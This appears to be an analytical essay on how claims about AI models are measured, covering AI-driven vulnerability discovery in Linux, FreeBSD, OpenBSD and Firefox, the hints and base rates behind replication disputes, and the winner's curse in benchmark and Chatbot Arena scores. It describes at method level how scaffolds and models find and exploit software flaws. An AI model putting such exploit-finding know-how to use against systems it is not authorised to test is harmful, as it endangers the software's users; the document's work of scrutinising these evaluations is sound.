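Filtering worked in a later experiment, *slice*, in which the programmer noperator looked for Heelan's known flaw in about 26,000 lines of the same Linux component. A conventional code-analysis tool listed 1,722 places that might contain this type of flaw, and a limit on how many function calls could separate the relevant pieces of code reduced the list to 217. A small model, GPT-5 mini, cut it to nine, and the larger GPT-5 cut it to one, which was the flaw. The two models found it in all ten runs, at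 an average cost of $3.35.

That is far better than 8 in 100, but noperator knew the answer and had written the search query broadly enough to include it. One of the ten runs also returned a second report, which he had not reviewed when he published. His results show that the filter kept one particular true find and discarded nearly everything else, but not how many other real flaws, if any, were among the 216 rejected candidates.

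### Crash detectors and the 112 Firefox reports

Some flaws can be verified almost perfectly. One example is memory errors, which occur when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. AddressSanitizer, a widely used crash detector, adds checks that stop the program with an error message when this happens. An AI system that claims to have found a memory error can supply an input that triggers the message, and anyone can run the program on that input to confirm it. The main weakness of asking a person or another model to judge the written report is that their verdict can depend on how convincing it is, and this test avoids that problem.

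With such a detector, f is close to zero, so precision is close to 100% even if almost every run fails. Carlini and colleagues report no false positives from several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg. They also report that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's developer, and that all of them were true positives.

Finding no errors among 112 reports is strong evidence that the method is reliable, but if the 112 are a fair sample, the true share of false reports could still be as high as 2.6% at 95% confidence. The result also covers only the reports that Anthropic submitted, which came from a scan of nearly 6,000 files, according to a company statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). A precision of 100% among submitted reports is therefore compatible with a low success rate per run.

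Mozilla's response provides some confirmation from outside Anthropic. SC Media quotes Mozilla as saying that the reports included minimal test cases that let its security team quickly reproduce each problem. People at Anthropic had checked the first flaw by hand before reporting it. Mozilla then invited the company to send further finds in bulk without checking each one by hand. A maintainer can reasonably accept this when each report contains its own test, but it would work poorly for reports like those Heelan had to read.

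A crash detector reacts only to errors that occur while the program is running, so it cannot confirm a real flaw unless the AI system finds an input that triggers it. Anyone repeating the test needs an unmodified copy of the program, because an agent that can edit the code could introduce the crash itself.

### Flaws that cause no crash

A logic bug is a gap between what a program does and what its designers meant it to do. For example, a login function might let someone in without a password while using only the memory it is supposed to use and finishing without an error. A crash detector misses this bug because the rule the program broke exists only in a specification or in the developers' minds.

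Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect check when they search for logic bugs. They say Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish intended from actual behaviour, but they give no precision figure for its logic-bug reports comparable to the 112 out of 112 for Firefox.

Some logic bugs are still easy to confirm. If a report lists steps that get a stranger into a private account, a tester can repeat them, and hardly anyone would argue that the designers intended the result. Other bugs are harder to confirm because reviewers must judge whether the intended behaviour is itself a mistake. For example, Carlini and colleagues describe a place where Linux deliberately reveals an internal memory address to ordinary programs, which weakens one of its defences. Two competent reviewers might disagree about whether this is a bug, which would make it unclear what "precision" measures.

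Developers often ask another model to judge whether a find is real. In their own searches, Carlini and colleagues gave each bug report to a final Mythos Preview agent and asked whether it was real and interesting. Such a check can remove weak reports, but Iyengar's results on MATH-500 are a reason for caution. A model that made a plausible mistake may well accept the same mistake when it acts as the judge, and models may also raise false alarms about code that is already fixed.

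### Real crashes that matter little

Even a perfect crash detector can show only whether a crash is real. Of the 112 Firefox reports, 22 concerned security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), and SC Media reports that Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity. The search's precision is therefore 100% if any genuine bug counts as a find, 20% if only security flaws count, and 12.5% if only high-severity flaws count. All three figures are correct, but a headline about vulnerabilities should use the second or third. The other reports were still useful, since Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs in all.

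Anthropic's internal tests follow a similar pattern. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash the model could produce from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program's execution). Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 at levels 1 and 2, one at level 3, and none at levels 4 or 5. A count of all crashes would make Mythos Preview look a little more than twice as good as Opus 4.6 and hide the much larger difference at the top of the scale.

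A flaw can also be serious in principle but hard to exploit. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg that earlier reviewers and automated tests had missed, but the researchers thought it would be difficult to turn into a working attack. In Linux, it found several memory errors that an attacker could trigger over a network, but other defences prevented it from exploiting any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans.

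Severity ratings are meant to sort such cases without building an attack for each one. Professional reviewers checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if this agreement holds for the remaining reports, the model has found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities. But Anthropic sends the most severe finds to reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest. A random sample of all the reports would make the estimate more reliable.

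A working exploit is the strongest evidence that a flaw is severe. When Carlini and colleagues looked at a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, the source code initially suggested that a standard protection would make it harmless. But the protection did not cover that part of the code, and Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit. A failed attempt would not have shown that the flaw was harmless, because a better model, or the same model in another run, might still have exploited it.

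## Tests that already point to the answer

In Heelan's tests, o3 found the known flaw far more often in a short selection of Linux code than in a longer one. He could make the short selection because he already knew where the flaw was.

Anyone who tests a model on a published flaw already knows where the flaw is, and can reveal some of that knowledge through the choice of code or the wording of the prompt. The model's task is then easier than the original finder's. In April 2026, several companies argued over how much easier the task was when models were tested on flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

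### Three parts of a discovery

To discover a flaw, a system has to look at the code that contains it, recognise it there and confirm that it is real. The chance of discovery is the product of three probabilities:

P(discovery) = P(looks in the right place) × P(recognises the flaw there) × P(confirms it)

Suppose two systems each recognise 90% of the flaws in any code they look at. One looks in the right place 80% of the time and confirms 90% of the flaws it recognises, so it discovers about 65% of all flaws. The other looks in the right place 10% of the time and confirms half of the flaws it recognises, so it discovers 4.5%. A tester who gives them the flawed code and tests only whether they recognise the flaw would score both at 90%.

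A system can also search all of the code, which raises the chance of looking in the right place to 100%. But it will then raise false alarms about some of the large amount of sound code it reads, which makes confirmation harder.

Anthropic's own search fell between these approaches. Carlini and colleagues report that in each run Claude had a whole program, a short prompt that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability, and the means to run the program and test its suspicions. Claude first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Each run then focused on one file, and the highest-rated files went first. The runs therefore had help with where to look, but that help came from Claude's own guess, made before anyone knew where the flaws were.

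### Eight models out of eight

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it. Within two days, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, published a test of much smaller models on two of the flaws Anthropic had described. Most of these models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

One of the flaws was in FreeBSD's code for sharing files over a network. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the models only the function that contained it. He told them that the function handled credentials arriving over the network and that the credentials' stated length came from the incoming message. The flaw is a missing check on that length, so he had drawn their attention to the relevant value. Each model replied once, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which cost $0.11 per million tokens.

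The other was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Fort again supplied the function, with a hint to consider "wraparound", which occurs when a counter passes its maximum and starts again. The flaw depends on wraparound, but even with this hint, only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full explanation. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and the other six fell short, with grades from Fort ranging from B+ to F. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw critical, rated the OpenBSD code robust.

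Fort called these results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and wrote that they did not show open models discovering and exploiting the flaw on their own. Some coverage did not reflect this qualification. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* said that AISLE "was able to replicate many of Anthropic's published anecdotes" with smaller models. The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* said that small open models "hunt" the same bugs, although Fort had shown the models where to look.

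### The same function after its repair

A model that flags all code as vulnerable would also score eight out of eight. Soon after Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still flagged it as vulnerable.

Fort responded on 9 April by running seven models on both versions, up to three times each. All 20 runs on the flawed version reported the flaw, but only 6 of 19 runs on the repaired version called it safe. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw in every run on both versions, so their verdicts did not distinguish one version from the other. Pooled across all seven models, these results imply that a report of a flaw should raise a 50% estimate that the function is flawed to only 59%.

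This test is hard because the two versions are nearly identical, and Fort suspected that his prompt had encouraged the models to find a flaw. They would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. Their replies on the flawed version also described the actual error, and most correctly worked out how much space the function had left, so the models were not guessing blindly. But the patched-code results show that the original test had measured only whether models flag flawed code, not whether they can tell it from patched code.

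### From a function to a whole file

About a week after Anthropic's announcement, Fort tested models with less help in *System Over Model*. He built a simple scanner that reads every file separately. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws, then reviews its own findings over several rounds. Fort gave six models the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file without saying which function to examine. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b, which had been wrong about the repaired function in all three earlier runs, was right in all three runs on the repaired file.

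That is good evidence for Fort's view that a scaffold can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. However, he chose the file because he knew it contained the flaw, and the 17 correct results mean only that the scanner did not report that flaw. It may have raised other false alarms about the same file. Fort did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way.

Fort also tried the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had found in the encryption software OpenSSL. It reliably detected only a handful, and he put the one it detected most reliably in his results table. He discloses this and expects the scanner would miss most of the others. Someone who saw only the table would think the scanner was much better at finding OpenSSL flaws than it was.

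On 14 April, Vidoc Security, another security company, published *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026). It tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two large models already on general sale, with three runs per flaw. Vidoc gave the model the file, which the model divided into chunks, assigning a separate agent to each. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the encryption library Botan in every run. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both had only partial success on flaws in FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

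The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, so each run on it could produce 42 sets of findings. Vidoc Security does not report how many false alarms came with the correct finding. It reports that scanning a file cost less than $30, but knowing which file to scan saved a lot of money. At close to $30 per file, searching 1,000 files could cost nearly $30,000.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published three days later, argued the opposite. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models either the whole file or only the flawed function, with a plain request to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight runs in each condition. The table shows how many of the eight runs had a main finding that identified the right function and included a substantial part of the explanation (at least two of three elements for OpenBSD, and part of the mechanism for FreeBSD).

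| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

These counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run records, which differ by a run or so from its summary totals. For DeepSeek on the FreeBSD function, Semgrep reports no successes in its text. Even so, the models succeeded far more often with the function alone (about 53 of 80 runs) than with the whole file (3 of 80).

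Semgrep's data do not fully support its conclusion that none of the models could find the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". GPT-5.4 named the right FreeBSD function as its main finding in two runs on the whole file, which would have given a maintainer a useful lead. Eight failed runs are also too few to show that a longer campaign would fail. Mythos Preview had a thousand runs on OpenBSD, and nobody has published how often it finds the flaw when it starts on the right file.

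The results for Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD file are the hardest to reconcile. It succeeded in three of three runs for Vidoc and none of eight for Semgrep, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that Vidoc's agents each examined a small chunk of the file, and a run apparently counted as a success if any one of them reported the flaw, whereas Semgrep graded the main finding of a single answer about the whole file. If so, the result favours AISLE's argument, because the model divided the file without knowing where the flaw was.

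### The developer who committed the flaw

Niels Provos added the flawed code to OpenBSD in November 1998. On 29 April 2026, he joined the dispute with *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, which describes an experiment on that flaw (Provos, 2026). APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, republished the article in August.

Provos pointed his open-source scaffold, IronCurtain, at the code he knew to be flawed, so the agent did not have to find the location itself. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code, but could not start a copy of OpenBSD to test it, so its report had no proof. Provos then switched to Opus 4.6 and guided it by hand until it reproduced the crash on a running system.

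Provos's later searches are better evidence of discovery. After he improved the scaffold, it found previously unreported flaws and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In one of them, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an eighteen-year-old error. Provos still had to guide some of the confirmation, and a smaller model he tried could not run the scaffold. He puts the cost at $30 to $150 per investigation, depending on the model, but does not say how many investigations found nothing.

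### One flawed file in a thousand

Suppose a program has 1,000 files, one of which contains a flaw. A model recognises the flaw whenever it reads that file, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other files. If it reads all the files, it will report the flaw along with about 50 false alarms (0.05 × 999), for a precision of about 2%. The same model would score 100% on a test that included only the flawed file.

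To get down to one false alarm per true find, the model could wrongly flag no more than one in a thousand sound files. A second check that keeps the true find but wrongly passes 5% of the 50 false alarms would leave two or three. A model checking its own reports would probably let more through.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar has since run AISLE's scanner on a small sweep of this kind, covering about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the famous flaw. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 157 candidates and passed 30 of them as valid. He read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the flaw he was looking for. With GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner detected the famous flaw but classed it as uncertain and dropped it.

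Those misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar ran Gemma again on the right file, it found the flaw in all 17 runs, and the flaw passed GPT-OSS-20b's review in 11 of 14 further tries. The false alarms were the more lasting problem. He added a stage to check whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw, which cut Gemma's 30 findings to five. When he supplied the famous flaw separately, the stage kept it in all five tests. But he designed the stage after reading the false alarms it was meant to remove, so it may do less well on code he has not yet studied.

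Fort's own sweep was far larger, covering about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings survived the scanner's review, and he then examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence ratings. This kept the work manageable, but finding a real flaw also depended on the scanner ranking it highly. If 500 findings survived and the ranking were no better than random, a given real flaw among them would have an 8% chance of being in the top 40.

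The ranking evidently put some real flaws near the top. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug from the sweep, and the project's security team was investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. Fort spent under $100 on model use for all the experiments in that post. Nobody had given the scanner the locations of these bugs, so they count as discoveries, although Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 turned out to be false.

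He then gave the file with the 26-year-old bug to all six models, and they found it in 17 of 19 runs. This again tests recognition, and the bug was in the test because one of the cheapest models had already found it. Bugs chosen this way are likely to be easy for cheap models.

### What AISLE and its critics can claim

AISLE's central argument is that choosing where to look doesn't require hindsight. A scaffold can split a program into functions and show each one to a cheap model, so a model will eventually see the flawed function in isolation, much as in Fort's first test. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the test was artificial, but it doesn't account for the hints, because no one would know to hint at wraparound before finding the flaw. A general prompt could list wraparound among many possible dangers, but Fort would have to test whether that works as well as the specific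 hint.

AISLE has also found real vulnerabilities. Fort, in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, reports that OpenSSL credited the company with 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities disclosed in three releases from September 2025 to April 2026. FreeBSD credited it with three that it found after Anthropic's showcase flaw was fixed. The projects' maintainers confirmed these flaws, so AISLE's full system can discover vulnerabilities without Mythos Preview. But that system is much more elaborate than a single question to a small model, and the credits don't show how many runs it made, how many of its reports were false or how much money was spent. AISLE had also been searching since mid-2025, so its totals cannot be compared directly with those from a few weeks of work with Mythos Preview.

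Semgrep objects that finding a flaw after someone else has published it means little without knowing how many false positives came with it. This is right, and it also applies to Vidoc's results. But Semgrep went too far in suggesting that AISLE's prompts made the flaws reliably findable, because six of the eight models failed on OpenBSD even with the hint. Semgrep also repeated part of AISLE's mistake when it concluded from its results on single functions that conventional tools should first pick out promising code for a model to examine. Semgrep had picked the function knowing that it was flawed, and did not test whether a conventional tool would have chosen it.

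Each company's conclusion suits its business. Anthropic sells access to models and gains if its newest one appears to have no equal. AISLE sells a system that can use many different models, so it gains if the choice of model matters little. Semgrep sells the kind of filtering it recommends, and Vidoc's article ends by promoting its own product. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the results than to the headlines. AISLE published its transcripts and Semgrep published its scores for every run, so readers can see where each headline goes beyond the evidence.

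Epoch AI, which sells none of these products, judged in June that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. It thought Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was probably that it produced fewer false positives and better judged which flaws matter. If that is right, the models differ mainly in how well they confirm flaws, which Fort's first test left out.

### A fair comparison

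None of these outside tests ran Mythos Preview under the same conditions as the other models. A fair comparison would give every system the same code, preferably a whole program with several flaws that the testers know about but don't point out. The flaws should be ones that could not have been in any model's training data, since a model may simply remember a published flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave this as a reason for searching for unknown flaws.

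Every system should also get the same hints. A tester could run each model on the whole program, then the right file, then the right function, and finally the function with a hint. The change in success between conditions would show how much each piece of help contributed. Semgrep ran a small version of this test, comparing files with functions, and found a larger difference between those two conditions than between most of the models.

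The budget should be a fixed sum of money for the whole search, so that a cheap model can make many more runs than an expensive one. AISLE's case depends on those extra runs, so a test that gives each model eight runs cannot assess it. One verifier should also judge every report by the same standard. Fort counted a FreeBSD answer as correct if it found the overflow, while Semgrep's top score also required specific details of the overflow's size, which no model supplied in any of the 80 FreeBSD runs. The reviewers could judge a limited number of reports from each system, say its 40 best, without knowing which system had written them. With that limit, a model that flags everything would use up its 40 places on false alarms.

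## The best of many versions on a noisy test

A developer who enters a test many times can have an advantage even if every system gets the same code, hints and budget. A version's score is its true ability, meaning the average score it would get over an endless supply of similar questions, plus an error. The error comes from which questions were on the test and from randomness in the model's answers. It is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so one version's score is right on average. But the highest of many scores is too high on average, because picking the highest tends to pick a version whose error raised its score (the winner's curse).

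Singh and colleagues prove this for any distribution of errors in an appendix to their paper on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a single score falls at or below some value x with probability F(x). The best of N independent scores is at or below x only if all N are, which has probability F(x)^N. That is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The best score is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed x, and its average is higher.

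### How large the excess is

The table gives the average error of the best score among N equally good versions, measured in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a single version's error. The versions' errors are assumed to be independent and to follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The last column applies this to a 500-question test where every version's true score is 70%. The standard error there is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points.

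| Versions (N) | Average error of the best score, in standard errors | √(2 ln N) | Excess on the 500-question test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 3.2 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 6.6 |

A developer with 27 versions whose true score is 70% would therefore see a best score of about 74%. Most of the excess comes from the first few versions, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 1.5 points. Statisticians often use the approximation √(2 ln N), but it is much too high when N is small. It is more than twice the correct value for two versions and 28% too high for 27, giving an excess of 5.3 points instead of 4.1.

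A test with 2,000 questions would halve the excess. To get the same reduction on the 500-question test, the developer would have to cut the number of versions from 27 to about four.

The excess matters most in a comparison with a developer that entered only one version. If one developer enters 27 versions and another enters one, and all 28 are equally good, the first developer has a 96% chance of getting the top score.

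### Why related versions share their luck

Developers usually make the versions they test by varying the further training of one base model, so the versions have learned from much the same text and have much the same gaps. If one version gets a question wrong because the question is ambiguous, depends on a rare fact or has a wrong answer key, the others will probably get it wrong too. If a test happens to contain many such questions, all the versions score low.

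Luck that all the versions share cannot decide which of them comes top. If the errors of any two versions have correlation ρ, each version's error can be written as

error = σ × (√ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × individual part)

Here σ is the standard error, and the two parts are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. Only the individual parts affect which version wins, so the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, this factor is 0.32, and the excess for 27 versions falls from 4.1 points to 1.3. That is close to the 0.9 points that Xu and colleagues estimated for the leader on SWE-bench Verified, which also has 500 tasks. The shared part still makes the published score uncertain by about 1.9 points, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

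The correlation is hard to measure because it depends on how the tests are combined. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, trained five versions of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and gave them two tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The correlation between versions was 0.90 when all the questions were pooled, but 0.46 when the two tests were weighted equally. GSM8K supplied less than 9% of the questions, but it contributed about 91% of the noise in the equally weighted score because shorter tests are noisier. The versions' errors were also much less correlated on GSM8K (0.40) than on MMLU (0.94).

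In the example with 27 versions, a correlation of 0.46 would leave an excess of 3.0 points. The correlation also depends on what a different test might have contained. When Yang and Chen let whole MMLU subjects vary instead of single questions, the correlation on the combined score rose to 0.92, which would leave an excess of 1.2 points. The correlation depends on the kind of training as well. Ten versions of a larger Qwen model that differed only in preference optimisation, a light form of training on pairs of better and worse answers, had a typical correlation of 0.81.

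Similarity between the tested versions reduces the winner's curse, but outsiders can seldom know by how much. For many leaderboard claims, ordinary noise is the larger problem. Yang and Chen examined 394 gaps between neighbouring entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even if nobody had tested hidden versions.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

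On Chatbot Arena, similarity between versions does much less to limit the inflation from picking the best score than it does on a test where every version answers the same questions. Each version gets its own opponents, questions and voters, so even two identical copies have nearly independent errors.

The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β. Model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^(βj − βi)). The site then converts the strengths into points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

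To find out who was testing in private, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 27 private versions to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They found 16 more from Meta on the leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. They report that Meta then released one model, which took second place.

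A model's answer about its own origin is imperfect evidence. Some of the site's own experimental systems gave answers identifying them as OpenAI or Google models, and seven of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on four answers or fewer. The researchers could not identify 14 other private models. Even so, an error of several versions would hardly change the calculation, because luck raises the best score among 20 equally good versions almost as much as among 27. The larger gap is that the researchers never saw the private scores, so they could not measure what Meta gained or establish that it chose by Arena score.

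### When the versions are equally good

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck alone in March 2025. They submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the site's operator that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

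LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins in this experiment overlap, so the difference is only statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who could publish the score of 1069 and withdraw the 1052 would benefit from the noise. The site's official ranks account for the margins, which limits the effect on a model's rank but leaves its published score too high.

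LMArena estimated the gain from pre-release testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The highest score among 50 equally good versions is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so an 11-point gain implies a standard error of about 5 points. With 27 versions, the gain would then be about 10 points. The margins in the Aya-Vision experiment imply a standard error closer to 11 points, presumably because those copies had fewer votes, which would make the gain from 27 versions about 22 points. A model with a lead of 10 to 22 points wins only 51% to 53% of votes, but that lead can still move it up several places in a table where four models fit into a gap of 17 points.

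### When some versions are better

Suppose the true scores of the 27 versions on the 500-question test also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the same as the standard error. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about 5.7 points above the average version's true score. The version with that score will be about 2.8 points better than average, because better versions tend to score higher. The other 2.9 points are luck, and the developer would overstate the version's ability by that much if it reported the score. As the true differences grow relative to the noise, luck accounts for a smaller share of the gain.

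Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, a 38-point gap with nine other models in between. Two equally good versions would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so at least part of the gap is probably real.

The paper's most disputed figure comes from a simulation of up to 50 versions with an average strength of 1200. The paper gives two incompatible results, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in its summary and about 50 points from 20 in its main text. LMArena replied that the gain depends entirely on how widely the simulated scores vary, and that the researchers had chosen this arbitrarily. The two results do imply different standard deviations, about 65 points for the larger gain and 27 for the smaller.

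LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also objects that the simulation combines luck with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The criticism is fair, because if the scores have a standard deviation of 27 points and the standard error is 11, only about 8 of the 50 points would be luck. The simulation supports the claim that testing many versions raises the published score, but it is poor evidence for how much of the increase is luck.

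A comparison between companies can be unfair even when the gain is real. In a second simulation, Singh and colleagues gave one company several private tests and its rival a single submission. The first company could come out ahead even though its models were weaker on average. Its listed version might really be better than the one its rival submitted, but the rival might have had an equally good version that it never tested.

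The two sides disagree about whether rivals had the same opportunity. LMArena said any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. But it promised to state this rule explicitly in future, which suggests developers could easily have missed it. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, found no private versions from academic laboratories.

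### When users receive a different model

A score can also belong to a model that the public cannot use. The Arena's operator said that Meta's entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator said it was adding the downloadable Llama 4 Maverick to the site separately.

Even a perfectly accurate score would have misled users here, because it measured an experimental version, not the model they were getting. More votes on that version would not have fixed this, but testing the released model would.

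The leaderboard's operator first responded to *The Leaderboard Illusion* by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. That rule guards against a developer releasing a different model from the one that earned the published score. But as Willison objected, a developer can still submit dozens of versions, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished.

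### What the operator changed

In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Its *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 made every score from anonymous testing preliminary until the model had "enough fresh votes", however many versions the developer had tested. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* also committed the site to publishing all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025.

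The site has since shortened its name to Arena. By April 2026 it was also listing some models shortly before their general release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires developers of such models to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Fresh votes are a good remedy for luck because they weren't used to choose the version. However, the rules do not require Arena to discard the earlier votes. If those votes still count, and a model's first 3,000 overstate its score by 11 points, adding 2,000 fresh votes reduces the error only to about 6.6 points. Reducing it to about one point would take 27,000 fresh votes.

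Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, including a limit on private versions (they suggested three at a time) and permanent publication of every score. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test as many versions as the site's capacity allows, and Arena shares the private results only with the developer. Leaderboard readers therefore can't tell whether a listed model was the only version its developer tested or the best of 27.

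### Repeated tuning against one test

The arithmetic so far assumes that the developer made all the versions before seeing any scores. But developers often test one version, change it in response to the result and test it again, so chance gains in the score can accumulate.

Suppose a developer tries 27 changes to a model, none of which has any true effect. Each one randomly moves the model's score on a test up or down, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Picking the single best change would give an apparent gain of 2.0 points on average. If the developer instead makes the changes one after another and keeps each one that raises the score, the average gain is 0.4 points per round, or nearly 11 points after 27 rounds if the shifts add up. Real changes affect many of the same questions, so the total would be smaller. The developer still ends up with only one finished model, so counting finished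 versions would not show how many changes were tried.

For this reason, the guarantees of Yang and Chen's method do not cover versions developed from benchmark feedback. A fresh set of questions would expose the false gain in the example, because the changes helped only with the old questions.

Chatbot Arena has a steady supply of new questions, but Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions visitors asked Cohere's models in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Private testing also gives a developer more of these questions to learn from. When Cohere went from one version on the site to three, its share of the questions collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

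To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, drawing 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from Arena users. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, showed no matching gain, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

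LMArena pointed out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, which is a reason not to expect the same doubling from human voters on the live site. The experiment is still good evidence that training on Arena data can raise scores on Arena-like questions without improving a model more generally.

A model tuned to the tastes of Arena visitors will keep its gain when new visitors vote, because they tend to ask similar questions and prefer similar answers. Its Arena score may accurately measure what those visitors like, but a buyer who wants a model for another purpose, such as finding flaws in code, would need a test of that work.

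## Choosing which results and settings to show

A developer can also be selective after testing, by choosing which examples, targets, settings and scoring rules to present. The model stays the same, and every published number may be correct.

### From 100 Linux flaws to two examples

In the Linux experiment, Carlini and colleagues let Mythos Preview choose 40 of 100 known flaws, and it exploited more than half of the 40. It chose before anyone knew which attempts would work, much as an attacker would, so the success rate above 50% is a fair measure of its performance on flaws it selected as promising. The rate is a poor guide to flaws in general because the model never tried the other 60. If 21 of the 40 attempts succeeded, it might have exploited anywhere from 21 to 81 of the full 100.

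Carlini and colleagues chose their two showcase examples after seeing the results, and those two are less than a tenth of the successes. Their post therefore shows some of the model's most impressive work on old flaws. For previously unknown flaws, it shows some of the model's least impressive work, because most of those flaws were still unpatched and the exploits the researchers could discuss were, they say, the simplest ones.

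With old flaws, the model may also have remembered a published solution, and in a few cases it did refer to one. The researchers doubt that memory explains the results, because the model wrote similarly sophisticated exploits for new flaws, but outsiders cannot yet examine most of those. As a partial remedy, Anthropic published hashes (digital fingerprints) of 15 unreleased documents. When it releases a document that matches its hash, readers will know that the company already had it in April, but they still won't know how many attempts failed.

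### From 198 reviewed reports to thousands

The April estimate of over a thousand more critical flaws relied on reviewers agreeing with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 reports. Those reports were not a random sample, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about four percentage points, does not apply.

A larger check followed on 22 May in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had by then assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed 1,587 as real (90.6%) and 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%).

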